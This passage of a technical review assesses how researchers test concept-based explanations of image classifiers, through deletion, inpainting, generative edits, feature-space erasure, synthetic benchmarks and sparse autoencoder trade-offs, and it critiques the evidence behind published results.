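The area removed also complicates this test. ACE's segments overlap, and five concepts could cover most of the object in a photo. Removing concepts in random order gives some idea of how much any removal affects the model's predictions, but the concepts picked at random may cover less of the picture than the important ones.

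Grobrügge and colleagues ran similar tests on ImageNet, which they call C-Deletion and C-Insertion, to check HU-MCD's importance scores. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as the top concepts are removed and rise quickly as they are added. Grobrügge and colleagues report that HU-MCD attributed importance more faithfully than existing methods. This comparison needs care because the methods cut pictures into different regions. If one method's top concept is the whole side of a van and another's is the logo, removing the first will usually lower accuracy more, whichever method ranks its own concepts better. Removing regions also cannot test a cue that people cannot see or outline.

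### Pasting concepts onto a blank picture

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognize a class from its concepts alone, when the concepts are no longer arranged as an object. For each class, they made 100 pictures by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. A picture for "zebra" might contain scattered patches of striped skin but no whole zebra.

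The model classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Both results are far above chance, which is 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes, although the paper gives it as 0.001%. Patches of basketball jerseys, lionfish and king snakes were enough for the model to predict the correct class, which fits earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and local detail.

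This is good evidence that the top concepts are often sufficient as a set. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because the model might recognise a zebra equally well from the outline of its body. For many classes, the model also didn't recognise most of the pasted pictures, either because the arrangement of the parts matters or because it had never seen anything like them.

A classifier has to choose some class, so a concept can also be sufficient for a prediction even when the classifier has very little confidence in it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, looked for small sets of pixels from which a classifier still predicts the original class. In a photo of a washbasin, a small patch was enough to keep "washbasin" as the top class, but the classifier's confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. Across their models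 and datasets, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image. When the pixels also had to be necessary and restore the original confidence, they took up about 53% on average.

### When the mask changes the prediction

The main objection to deletion tests is that an image with a covered region is unlike the photos the model trained on. If someone covers a van's wheel with a grey disc and the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing wheel or the disc itself. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many fill colours are not neutral and can bias predictions. The shape of the covered region can also reveal what was there, since a wheel-shaped patch under a van still suggests a wheel. Filling the region can therefore make a concept look more or less necessary than it is.

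When a picture looks unnatural, the model's success is usually more informative than its failure. If the model still recognises a van with a grey disc over the wheel, the visible wheel probably wasn't necessary. If it fails, the cause could be the hidden wheel or the disc itself. The successes with the pasted pictures are more informative for the same reason, since the model recognised the zebra despite the strange background.

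One response is to avoid filling the region at all. Vision transformers can leave out the patches that show the concept, and HU-MCD's layer-by-layer masking serves the same purpose for convolutional networks. According to Grobrügge and colleagues, earlier tests found that this masking preserved accuracy better than filling the region with a colour. Avoiding a fill removes the need to choose a colour, but the shape of the visible part may still be unusual.

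A simple control would be to remove random regions of the same size and shape. If hiding a wheel changes 60% of predictions and hiding an equally large patch elsewhere changes 50%, most of the effect has little to do with wheels.

### Painting over a concept

Another approach is to replace the concept with something plausible. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) does this one concept at a time. A multimodal language model lists the items it detects in a photo, a segmentation model finds the region for each item, and an inpainting model fills that region to match its surroundings. The resulting drop in the classifier's confidence measures the concept's importance. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models whose activations aren't available.

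Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that locates concepts from a network's activations, on 15,380 photos from the Broden dataset. They removed both methods' regions in the same way. For a ResNet50, removing one concept lowered confidence by an average of 47.2% with OCCAM and 44.2% with CE-FAM. Removing the concept with the largest effect in each photo lowered it by an average of 93.9% with OCCAM and 84.1% with CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable concepts in 99.6% of the photos, while CE-FAM found them in 82.0%.

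The average overstates how much confidence drops, because it counts a removal that raises the classifier's confidence as zero change. Suppose four removals change confidence by −20%, +20%, −10% and +10%. The true average is zero, but this calculation gives a drop of 7.5%. It is used for both methods, so it doesn't explain OCCAM's lead. The drop for the most damaging concept also tends to be larger when a method proposes more concepts, because each one is another chance of a large drop.

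To check for artefacts, Russo and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how much the set of edited pictures differed from the set of originals. The distances were very small, 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, so they conclude that the drops in confidence reflect the missing concepts and not poor image quality. But the distance is also low because most of each picture is unchanged, and a score for a whole set can't show whether an odd patch changed a particular prediction. The main comparison has no control with random regions of equal size. Inpainting can also restore what it was meant to remove. For example, if a wheel is removed from a picture of a van, the inpainting model may well paint in another one.

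In a further test on image-text models, Russo and colleagues chose the three most influential concepts for each model, adjusting for their size. They first removed the least influential of the three.

| Model | Original accuracy | One concept removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| SigLIP | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

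Each of these models lost more than 60% of its accuracy when a single concept was removed. This is less striking than it would be for a minor detail, because OCCAM's list of concepts can include the class itself. In its explanation for macaws, "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw" all had very large effects, while "beak" and "eye" had small ones. A language model's summary said that the classifier appears to rely on high-level categories. A simpler explanation is that removing the "parrot" or the "macaw" means painting out the whole bird, which leaves the classifier no bird to recognise. The small effects of the beak and eye show only that the classifier can recognise the bird without one of them when the rest is visible.

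### Generating a picture without the concept

An image generator can change a concept that has no clear outline, such as a person's age, and can adjust the rest of the picture to match. Bjøru and colleagues use such edits to estimate the probability of sufficiency, which comes from the theory of causation:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(\hat y_{\mathrm{do}(z = z')} = \hat y' \;\big|\; z, \hat y\big)$$

This is the probability that a picture with the concept value $z$ and the prediction $\hat y$ would have had the prediction $\hat y'$ if the concept had been set to $z'$. The notation "do" means changing the concept rather than selecting other pictures that already differ in it.

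In a second experiment, a classifier sorted faces into young and old. Adding grey hair to people classified as young changed the result to "old" for 31.8% of 1,505 photos (58.0% for men and 18.1% for women). Adding glasses changed the result for only 0.2%, and removing makeup changed it for almost none.

The same numbers also measure how often a concept is necessary. If a concept has only two values and changing it changes the prediction, the original value was necessary for the original prediction. Not having grey hair was therefore necessary for the answer "young" in 31.8% of the photos. This percentage is more informative than a yes or no for the whole class, because a concept can be necessary in one photo and irrelevant in another. The inference is weaker for concepts with three or more values, because finding that grey hair changes the prediction doesn't tell us whether blond hair would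 also have changed it.

The results depend on how well the generator isolates a concept. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures with grey hair were poorer in quality, presumably because the training data contained few examples, and that this may have contributed to the effect. Some other results also look suspicious and may reflect side effects of the generator. For example, adding stubble to young women whom the other classifier had labelled "not attractive" changed the answer to "attractive" for 13.9% of them. Running each photo through the generator without changing any concept would help measure these side effects.

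Researchers who use generated pictures must also decide what else should change along with a concept. Makeup can make a nose look pointier and eyebrows look more arched. When Bjøru and colleagues let makeup affect these features, adding it changed the model's answer from "not attractive" to "attractive" for an estimated 41.0% of young women. When they changed only the makeup, the estimate was 35.3%. The first estimate is of what would happen if these women wore makeup, while the second covers only the makeup's direct effect, so the right one to use depends on the question. The first also relies on a causal diagram, which Bjøru and colleagues derived from correlations in the data, using a language model to choose the direction of cause and effect.

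### Erasing a concept in feature space

Researchers can remove a concept from the model's activations instead of editing the picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* compares three ways to do this. It gets a direction for each concept by running captions that mention the concept through CLIP's text encoder. For classifiers other than CLIP, one learned linear map converts the classifier's activations into CLIP's feature space, and another converts them back after the concept is removed.

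The method that the paper proposes, Ortho, sets the strength of the unwanted concepts to zero, keeps the strength of every other listed concept, and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. The new activations are

$$r = z - CG^{+}(C^{\top}z - t)$$

where $z$ is the original activation vector, the columns of $C$ are the concept directions, and $t$ lists the desired strengths. $G$ is $C^{\top}C$, and $G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse. Another method, SpLiCE, rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions and leaves out the unwanted one. LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Nonlinear layers might still detect it.

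Erasing one concept can disturb others because their directions are rarely perpendicular. For example, in a two-dimensional space, "logo" might have the direction (1, 0) and "livery" the direction (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (1, 1) then has a logo strength of 1 and a livery strength of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Simply deleting the logo's direction leaves (0, 1), which reduces the livery strength to 0.8. If the prediction changes, the weakened livery may be responsible.

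Ortho gives (0, 1.75) instead, which keeps the livery at 1.4 by raising the second activation from 1 to 1.75. If that activation also carries information about a concept missing from the list, such as roof shape, that information changes too. So even a method designed to protect other concepts can protect only those on the list. Erogullari and colleagues found that removing the direction for a timestamp made a classifier less accurate on ordinary photos, which is a practical effect of this overlap.

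Activations can also become unnatural, as pictures can. SpLiCE rebuilds them from a few concepts even when it erases nothing, and for two VGG19 networks the rebuilding alone often changed the prediction. The researchers therefore dropped SpLiCE for those networks. For the others, they used only photos whose prediction stayed the same when every concept was kept. This avoids blaming a concept for a change caused by the rebuilding, but the results apply only to those photos.

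### Minimal sufficient and contrastive sets

If either the logo or the siren lights alone are enough for a model to predict "police van", erasing one concept at a time makes both look unimportant, because the prediction doesn't change. The paper instead looks for minimal sufficient sets, which are enough for the prediction on their own (here {logo} and {lights}), and minimal contrastive sets, whose removal changes the prediction (here {logo, lights}).

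Each contrastive set must include at least one concept from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would preserve the prediction. Suppose the lights count only together with the van's livery. The minimal sufficient sets are then {logo} and {lights, livery}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {logo, lights} and {logo, livery}. A single concept is therefore necessary only if it belongs to every sufficient set, and no concept does in this example.

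Finding these sets takes a great deal of computation. Proving that two concepts from a list of 300 are sufficient would require checking the prediction for all 2²⁹⁸ combinations of keeping or erasing the other 298. The paper replaces these checks with a single one in which all the other concepts are erased. This is valid if the model is monotonic, meaning that once it gives the original prediction, restoring more of the picture's concepts never changes that prediction.

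Real image classifiers break this rule. Kelly and Chockler found a small part of a photo that was enough for the answer "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more of the photo's pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the answer to a young newt. The classifier again answered "ladybug" for the whole photo. Concepts can fail in the same way. In the concept-based study, researchers took sets that had passed the single check, restored up to ten other concepts one by one, and checked the prediction each time. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of these checks, depending on the network and class.

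The paper concludes that sufficiency holds in the great majority of nearby cases. That is fair for the classes near 99%, but not for the one at 53%, where a "sufficient" set failed almost half of these checks. The claims about contrastive sets are more reliable because they don't require the model to be monotonic. A set is minimal and contrastive if erasing it changes the prediction and erasing any smaller part of it does not.

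When the researchers applied the method to real classifiers, they found many sets per photo. For cars that a ResNet18 had classified correctly, one search using Ortho found an average of 548 sufficient and 1,602 contrastive sets per photo. But ten or fewer sets were usually enough to cover all the photos of a class, and sets with one or two concepts tended to apply to more photos than larger ones. The large number of alternative sets suggests that few concepts are necessary by themselves, but it may also reflect near-duplicates in the concept list, since erasing "car" does little if "vehicle" remains.

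Some of the sets are plausible, such as those in which "harbour" was sufficient for some ships and "forest" for some deer, which suggests that the classifiers rely on backgrounds. It is harder to believe that "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's prediction of "annual crop" in satellite pictures of farmland. The researchers treat irrelevant concepts as possible signs that a model relies on accidental patterns. But a direction derived from captions about fairies may correspond to some colour or texture in satellite pictures. The erasure test can show that the direction affects the prediction, but not that its name describes what the model detected.

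### Training models to depend on their concepts

All these tests examine a model after training. Rountree and colleagues (2026) instead build causal requirements into the training of a model that predicts from labelled concepts. As in a bottleneck model, information reaches the output only through the concepts. Their necessity requirement concerns absent concepts, which should have no effect on the output. They add requirements for sufficiency and independence:

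$$h(0) + \sum_{j\,\text{present}} \Delta_j = Y \qquad\qquad h(M) - h(0) = \sum_j \Delta_j$$

Here $h$ computes the output from the concepts' representations $M$, $h(0)$ is its output when they are all zero, $Y$ is the correct output, and $\Delta_j$ is the change from switching on concept $j$ alone. Sufficiency means the separate contributions of the concepts that are present add up to the correct output. Independence means the contributions of all the concepts add up to the effect of switching them on together.

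Independence discourages one kind of redundancy, in which two concepts together add less to a class score than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose the logo alone adds 2 to the "police van" score, the lights alone add 2, and both together add only 2. A model trained for independence would have to make both together add 4. But if "police van" needs only 1 point to beat the next class, either concept is still enough, so neither is necessary in the ordinary sense.

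To evaluate their models on birds, Rountree and colleagues set each of 112 attributes, such as "has yellow belly", to absent, one at a time, and measured how much the output changed. They calculated what share of the total change came from attributes labelled present. If two present attributes cause changes of 3 and 2, and five absent ones cause changes of 1 each, the share is 5/10, or 50%. Their model scored 91.3%, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, although both predicted the attributes with more than 97% accuracy.

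The gap comes from the model's design, in which a concept set to zero contributes nothing to the output. These numbers are not evidence for the training requirements, because Rountree and colleagues did not use those requirements for the bird models. They tested the requirements on two control tasks, where they estimated each concept's effect in a different way.

| Task | Share from present concepts, with the requirements | Without them |
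|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement for aircraft is modest, and the one for driving is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The design made a larger difference here too. In an earlier model for the aircraft task, which identified the concepts almost as accurately, only 50.0% of the effect came from concepts that were present. With two of the four concepts present at any time, that is what one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all of them.

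A high share doesn't mean that each present concept is necessary. One attribute could account for nearly all of the 91.3%, or many could contribute without any single one being able to change the predicted species. Another difficulty is that the bird labels describe species rather than individual photos, so a bird's belly counts as yellow even if a branch hides it. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then activate that species' usual attributes, including some that aren't visible. Its predictions would still depend on those attributes inside the model. Rountree and colleagues therefore claim only to measure how the concepts affect the output, not how the picture's contents affect it.

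## Proofs and experiments on data with known concepts

When researchers paint over a wheel or erase a direction called "fairy", they have no list of the concepts the network really uses. Some researchers avoid this problem by making their own data from concepts they choose. They can then check whether a discovery method finds those concepts, and sometimes they can prove what it will find.

Some studies create artificial images and train a real network on them. Others generate the activations directly by adding up concept directions they choose. With artificial activations, researchers can answer questions about a sparse autoencoder (SAE) exactly, but this approach assumes that real networks also store concepts as directions that add up.

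### Five shapes out of fifteen

Yeh and colleagues generated 60,000 pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours. Each kind had an independent 50% chance of appearing. Every picture had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. A small convolutional network learned to predict the labels with 99.9% accuracy. The other ten shapes carry no information about the labels, so a correct explanation should consist of the five that do.

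Five methods each returned five concepts. Eight people judged each method by looking at the ten image patches closest to each concept and choosing the shape the patches had in common.

| Method | Correct concepts found, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based discovery (the new method) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
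| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

For ACE with segments, participants almost always agreed on what a concept showed, but they found only 2.75 of the five correct shapes on average. The remaining concepts were irrelevant shapes or duplicates. People agreeing on what a concept shows is therefore poor evidence that it matters to the network. This is hard to show with real photos.

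The test suits the new method because the method searches for concepts that recover the network's predictions and pushes different concepts apart. PCA and k-means only summarise the activations, and ACE was designed to explain one class of photos at a time. Shapes that appear independently are also easier to separate than a police logo and a light bar that always appear together.

### When unlabelled data determine the concepts

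A good result on one artificial dataset doesn't guarantee success on another. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, looked for conditions under which a method must find the true concepts. They assume that a list of numbers $z$, such as a bird's wing length and beak length, determines each picture, and that the network's activations are $e = Dz$ for some unknown invertible matrix $D$. A discovery method returns a matrix $M$ whose rows are concept directions. It identifies the concepts if, for every picture,

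$$Me = PSz$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the concepts and $S$ only rescales them. Each discovered concept then follows exactly one true concept.

Suppose that wing length and beak length are independent and, after rescaling, have the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and have that same distribution, so we can't tell from the activations alone whether the true concepts are "wing" and "beak" or "overall size" and "wing relative to beak". A method can distinguish these pairs only by making a further assumption.

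| Method | Assumption about how concepts occur | Assumption about how they are represented or drawn |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions in feature space |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one of them Gaussian | Directions at any angle |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each concept affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | None | Concepts affect pixels in perpendicular patterns, with relative strengths that vary between pictures |

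Leemann and colleagues proposed the last two methods, which use how small pixel changes affect the activations. Both also assume that the network does not respond to image changes that no concept could cause. The condition on relative strengths excludes cases such as dividing a sky into "left sky" and "right sky". If the two halves always affect the pixels equally strongly, a division into upper and lower sky would fit just as well.

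Experiments on two artificial datasets confirmed the proofs. In the first, three bars changed shade and a fourth moved up and down, so each concept affected its own region, but all the effects were equally strong. Only the disjoint method recovered these concepts. In the second, a single bar changed colour, width and position, so the affected regions overlapped, and only the independent method recovered the concepts.

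The results were less clear for real networks trained on pictures of simple 3D objects. With pairs of correlated concepts, the disjoint method did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its scores in those cases ranged from only 0.51 to 0.75. A score of 1 means that each discovered concept matches exactly one true concept. For a classifier trained on uncorrelated concepts, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint method only 0.37. When two concepts were strongly correlated, the disjoint method scored slightly higher than ICA, 0.44 to 0.41. To choose the better method for real photos, one would need to know how the true concepts are correlated before finding them.

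These proofs also assume that there are no more concepts than dimensions in the feature space, whereas researchers use SAEs because they expect more. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must find almost the same items. Both SAEs must reconstruct the activations accurately, items that are active together must point in sufficiently different directions, and no two items may always occur together. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the SAEs are right, but if they disagree about the concepts, at least one of them must be wrong.

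### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

The logo and the light bar break the condition on items that always occur together. Mencattini and colleagues explain why an SAE might merge such concepts even if it trains perfectly. They treat an activation vector as the sum of the directions $v_\ell$ of the concepts present, and describe an SAE with $m$ items $d_1, \dots, d_m$ by three quantities:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert_0 \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

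The rate $R$ is the average number of active items, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The polysemanticity $P$ measures how far the items are, on average, from pointing along a single true concept. An item that points along "wheel" contributes 0 to $P$. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each and contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of three contributes 0.67. Researchers can measure rate and distortion for any SAE, but they need the true concept directions to calculate polysemanticity.

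Because the formula uses only each item's best match, a dictionary in which every item means "wheel" has a polysemanticity of 0, even though its items are duplicates and it can't represent a logo. Low polysemanticity is therefore closer to within-concept consistency than to separability or completeness.

The most general result concerns the lowest rate that an SAE can achieve with a distortion of at most $D_0$ and a polysemanticity of at most $P_0$:

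$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\{R(\theta) : D(\theta)\le D_0,\; P(\theta)\le P_0\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for an SAE. By the monotonicity theorem, this lowest rate can't fall when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter. Every SAE that meets a limit of 0.2 also meets a limit of 0.5, so the best SAE under the looser limit uses no more items than the best under the stricter one. For the same reason, a stricter limit can't reduce the lowest possible distortion at a fixed rate.

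The theorem holds for any data and any kind of SAE, but the same proof would work for a limit on any other property. Mencattini and colleagues write that greater monosemanticity is "never a free lunch", which is stronger than what they prove, because the lowest rate may stay the same, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

To calculate the cost, they make stronger assumptions. The concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is either fully present or absent. The SAE has no offsets, and its items are simple sums of concepts. If the SAE is also monosemantic, never reports an absent concept and never uses two items for the same one, then

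$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert_0$$

where $c$ lists which concepts are present, so the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. Each concept that the SAE reports adds 1 to the rate and removes 1 from the distortion. Suppose that 90% of photos show wheels, 60% a logo and 50% a light bar, an average of two concepts per photo. An SAE with items for only wheels and logos has a rate of 1.5 and a distortion of 0.5.

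### The smallest case

Now suppose that every photo shows both a logo and a light bar, and only one item may be active. An item for "logo" reconstructs $v_1$ but not $v_2$, which has length 1, so the distortion is 1. An item that points halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$, $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, can reconstruct both exactly with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$.

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
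|---|---|---|---|
| "Logo" alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One merged item | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Logo" and "light bar" as separate items | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training for accurate reconstruction with one active item therefore favours the merged concept. A monosemantic dictionary can match its accuracy only by using twice as many items. Mencattini and colleagues prove a general version under their stronger assumptions. If no monosemantic SAE with *k* active items can match the best polysemantic one, any monosemantic SAE that does must use more than *k* on average.

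Merging the logo and the light bar can reduce distortion even when the two sometimes appear apart. If they never appear apart, one could object that they are a single concept in that dataset, and that the merged item is polysemantic only because someone decided they are separate.

Suppose there are three concepts, the logo (*i*), the light bar (*j*) and the wheel (*k*), but the dictionary has room for only two items, both of which may be active. If the logo is the rarest concept, the best monosemantic dictionary leaves it out. Replacing the "light bar" item with one that responds when the logo and the light bar appear together lowers the distortion if

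$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a photo shows exactly those two concepts, and so on. In words, merging helps if the light bar appears with the logo more often than without it. If 40% of photos show a light bar and 30% show a logo, always next to a light bar, the distortion falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The cost is that no item now responds to light bars that appear alone.

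Merging two concepts can lower the distortion even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose the logo and the light bar each appear in 60% of photos, independently of each other, and wheels are at least as common. The logo and light bar then appear together in 36% of photos, and the light bar appears without the logo in 24%. Merging them lowers the distortion from 0.60 to 0.48. The benefit depends on how often the concepts appear together.

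Simulations with 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space showed the same trade-off. Tightening the limit on any one of the three quantities worsened the best combinations of the other two. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the concepts being perpendicular. In another run, an SAE began with nearly monosemantic items, but they became mixtures as training reduced the distortion.

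Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing an SAE's polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires different training data, not a different architecture or training method. This follows only if the SAE is already the best possible, since a poorly trained one may have room to improve on all three.

### Accurate reconstruction of the wrong concepts

Other experiments with artificial activations suggest that many SAEs miss the true concepts even when they have enough items. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 items and a target of 20 active items. Three common types accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them with one of the two methods used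 to generate the data.

A more flexible encoder can make this problem worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from concepts that were correlated, nested and more numerous than the dimensions that held them. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select dictionary items one at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting overlap between the concepts' directions, without learning the true concepts.

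An SAE can also get the strengths of concepts wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives an exact solution for a simplified SAE and shows that it underestimates the strength of concepts that share their dimensions with many others. In one example, the strongest concept has a true strength of 1.0, but the SAE shrinks it so much that another concept, recovered at 0.5, appears strongest. Explaining the image by its most active concept would then name the wrong one.

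### One visual concept split across several items

SAEs can also split a concept that should stay whole. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, by Mencattini, Montagna, Locatello and others, examines this in vision transformers. An item for "grass" may respond to only some patches of a lawn, while other items respond to the rest.

An ordinary SAE processes each patch separately. Its training loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches together with their item strengths doesn't change it. The loss can be the same whether one item covers a whole lawn or two items alternate from patch to patch, provided both versions are equally sparse and reconstruct the patches equally well. Real activations do depend on the layout. A patch's neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of patches chosen at random from the same picture.

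The proposed method, Spatial-SAE, divides the item strengths at each patch into a smooth part $s_i$, which neighbouring patches should share, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small objects. It adds this term to the training loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left[\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2 + \kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\right]$$

The sums over $\{i,j\}$ cover neighbouring patches, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each connection, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the whole term. The constant $\kappa$ stops the last sum from making the loss arbitrarily low. For four patches in a row with connections of weight 1, an item in the smooth part with strengths 1, 1, 1, 1 adds nothing to the first sum. Strengths of 1, 1, 0, 0 add 1, and strengths of 1, 0, 1, 0 add 3. In the local part, contrast between neighbours lowers the loss instead.

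The first experiment tested the method on artificial activations, arranged on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, with 256 known concepts in 32 dimensions. Some concepts covered smooth regions and others covered small, broken-up spots. For each of four types of SAE, the table shows in how many of 300 matched runs the spatial version did better than the ordinary one. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active items across a batch.

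| SAE type | Better reconstruction | Closer match to true concepts | Lower polysemanticity | More often active on the right patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 300 | 296 | 288 | 300 |
| ReLU | 0 | 257 | 263 | 255 |
| TopK and BatchTopK (each) | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The paper summarises this as better recovery in 288 of 300 settings. That figure is about the average across the four SAE types for each of the three recovery measures. For three types, better concepts came with worse reconstruction, as expected from the trade-off. The JumpReLU version improved on both, so the ordinary JumpReLU SAE can't have been the best possible SAE.

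The spatial version had an important advantage in this comparison because it received the smooth and local parts of the artificial activations separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a further test with TopK SAEs, access to the two parts without the spatial term was enough to beat the ordinary SAE on each measure of recovery in 98% to 99% of 159 settings. Adding the spatial term at the strength used in the main test improved recovery further in 80% to 85% of settings. The term therefore helps, but its contribution is smaller than the 288 wins suggest.

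### Gains and costs on DINOv2

With real activations, Spatial-SAE has to estimate the two parts itself. It predicts the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours and uses a second encoder for the rest. The experiment uses DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a collection of photos in which people have labelled every region.

One measure was how well the best single item for each labelled class matched that class's regions, as a percentage of the score of a simple classifier trained on the same activations. For TopK SAEs with 16 active items per patch, this rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Region coherence, which compares patches from the same region with equally distant patches from different regions, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model that wasn't told which SAE it was judging also rated the spatial items as more consistent for all four types of SAE.

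The share of variation that the SAE reconstructed fell from 70.4% to 52.4%. The paper calls this drop modest, but its results at other levels of sparsity suggest that the drop is substantial.

| TopK SAE | Active items per patch | Variation reconstructed | Match to labelled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
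| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3% |

The spatial SAE needed 256 active items to reconstruct about as much as the ordinary SAE did with 16, and with that many it no longer had an advantage in matching the labelled regions. However, the ordinary SAE's match with those regions was at most 58.0% at every sparsity tested, so making it sparser would not have produced the same gain.

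The lost accuracy was mostly in fine detail, which the paper describes as the part of the activations that contains no concepts. That may be true of lawns and ceilings, but a classifier can depend on a small badge or the edge of a beak. The researchers didn't test whether the lost detail affects a model's predictions, so they showed gains in understandability and consistency but not in necessity.

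The improvement in region coherence is also weaker evidence than the improvement in matching labelled regions, because the spatial term rewards something very similar to coherence. When the term was 100 times stronger than in the final version, coherence was far higher but the match to labelled regions collapsed. The gains at the chosen strength carried over to COCO-Stuff, another labelled photo collection, without further tuning. The match to labelled regions improved by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the type of SAE.

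### From artificial data to real photos

Leemann and colleagues treat recovery of known concepts as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on artificial data in which its assumptions hold is hard to trust on photos. Success on such data is much weaker evidence than failure, because methods that do well on it can lose their advantage on real activations.

Nelson and colleagues found that an SAE can be more stable than another on artificial activations but less stable on real ones. On artificial activations with 4,096 randomly chosen directions, matched items from separate training runs of their most elaborate SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.606 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On DINOv2, the elaborate SAE scored 0.807 and the ordinary one 0.836. The researchers suspect that the elaborate SAE is difficult to train on real activations. The JumpReLU version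 of Spatial-SAE always reconstructed the artificial activations better than its ordinary counterpart, but on DINOv2 it accounted for only 41.4% of the variation, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary version.

Yeh and colleagues also got different results on artificial shapes and photos of animals. PCA found slightly more of the correct shapes than k-means. In the animal test, ten people looked at four pictures of a concept and chose which of three new pictures belonged with them. They were right 60% of the time for k-means and 26.7% for PCA, below the 33% expected from guessing. The different tasks may explain part of this change, because the animal test measured whether people could recognise a concept rather than whether it was correct. Correctness couldn't be measured for the animal photos because there is no list of their true concepts.

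Human labels can partly replace such a list. Leemann and colleagues analysed a classifier trained on photos of 200 bird species and compared the discovered concepts with labelled attributes. One concept ran from black birds to white birds and matched the attribute "primary colour: white". However, as with Network Dissection, a concept that matches no label isn't necessarily wrong.

Klotz and colleagues describe two kinds of test whose images fall between artificial shapes and ordinary photos. One uses collages of distinct objects and checks whether each kind of object has an SAE item that activates when it is present. The other uses SUB, a dataset of generated bird pictures in which one attribute has been swapped for another. SUB was designed for concept bottleneck models, and Klotz and colleagues point out that SAEs still lack a comparable test on complex pictures. Even with such a test,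 researchers would know which attribute they had changed, but not whether the network represents it as a separate concept.

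## Experiments that strengthen one requirement and measure the others

Researchers can test whether two requirements conflict in a real network by giving one more weight while a method looks for concepts, then measuring the other. Comparing finished methods is less informative. For example, people could recognise MCD's concepts but struggled to tell them apart, and MCD differs from other methods in too many ways to identify the cause. The trade-off that Mencattini and colleagues proved doesn't show whether the requirements conflict in a real network either, because it concerns the best possible SAE, and a trained one may fall well short of that.

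### Separability and consistency

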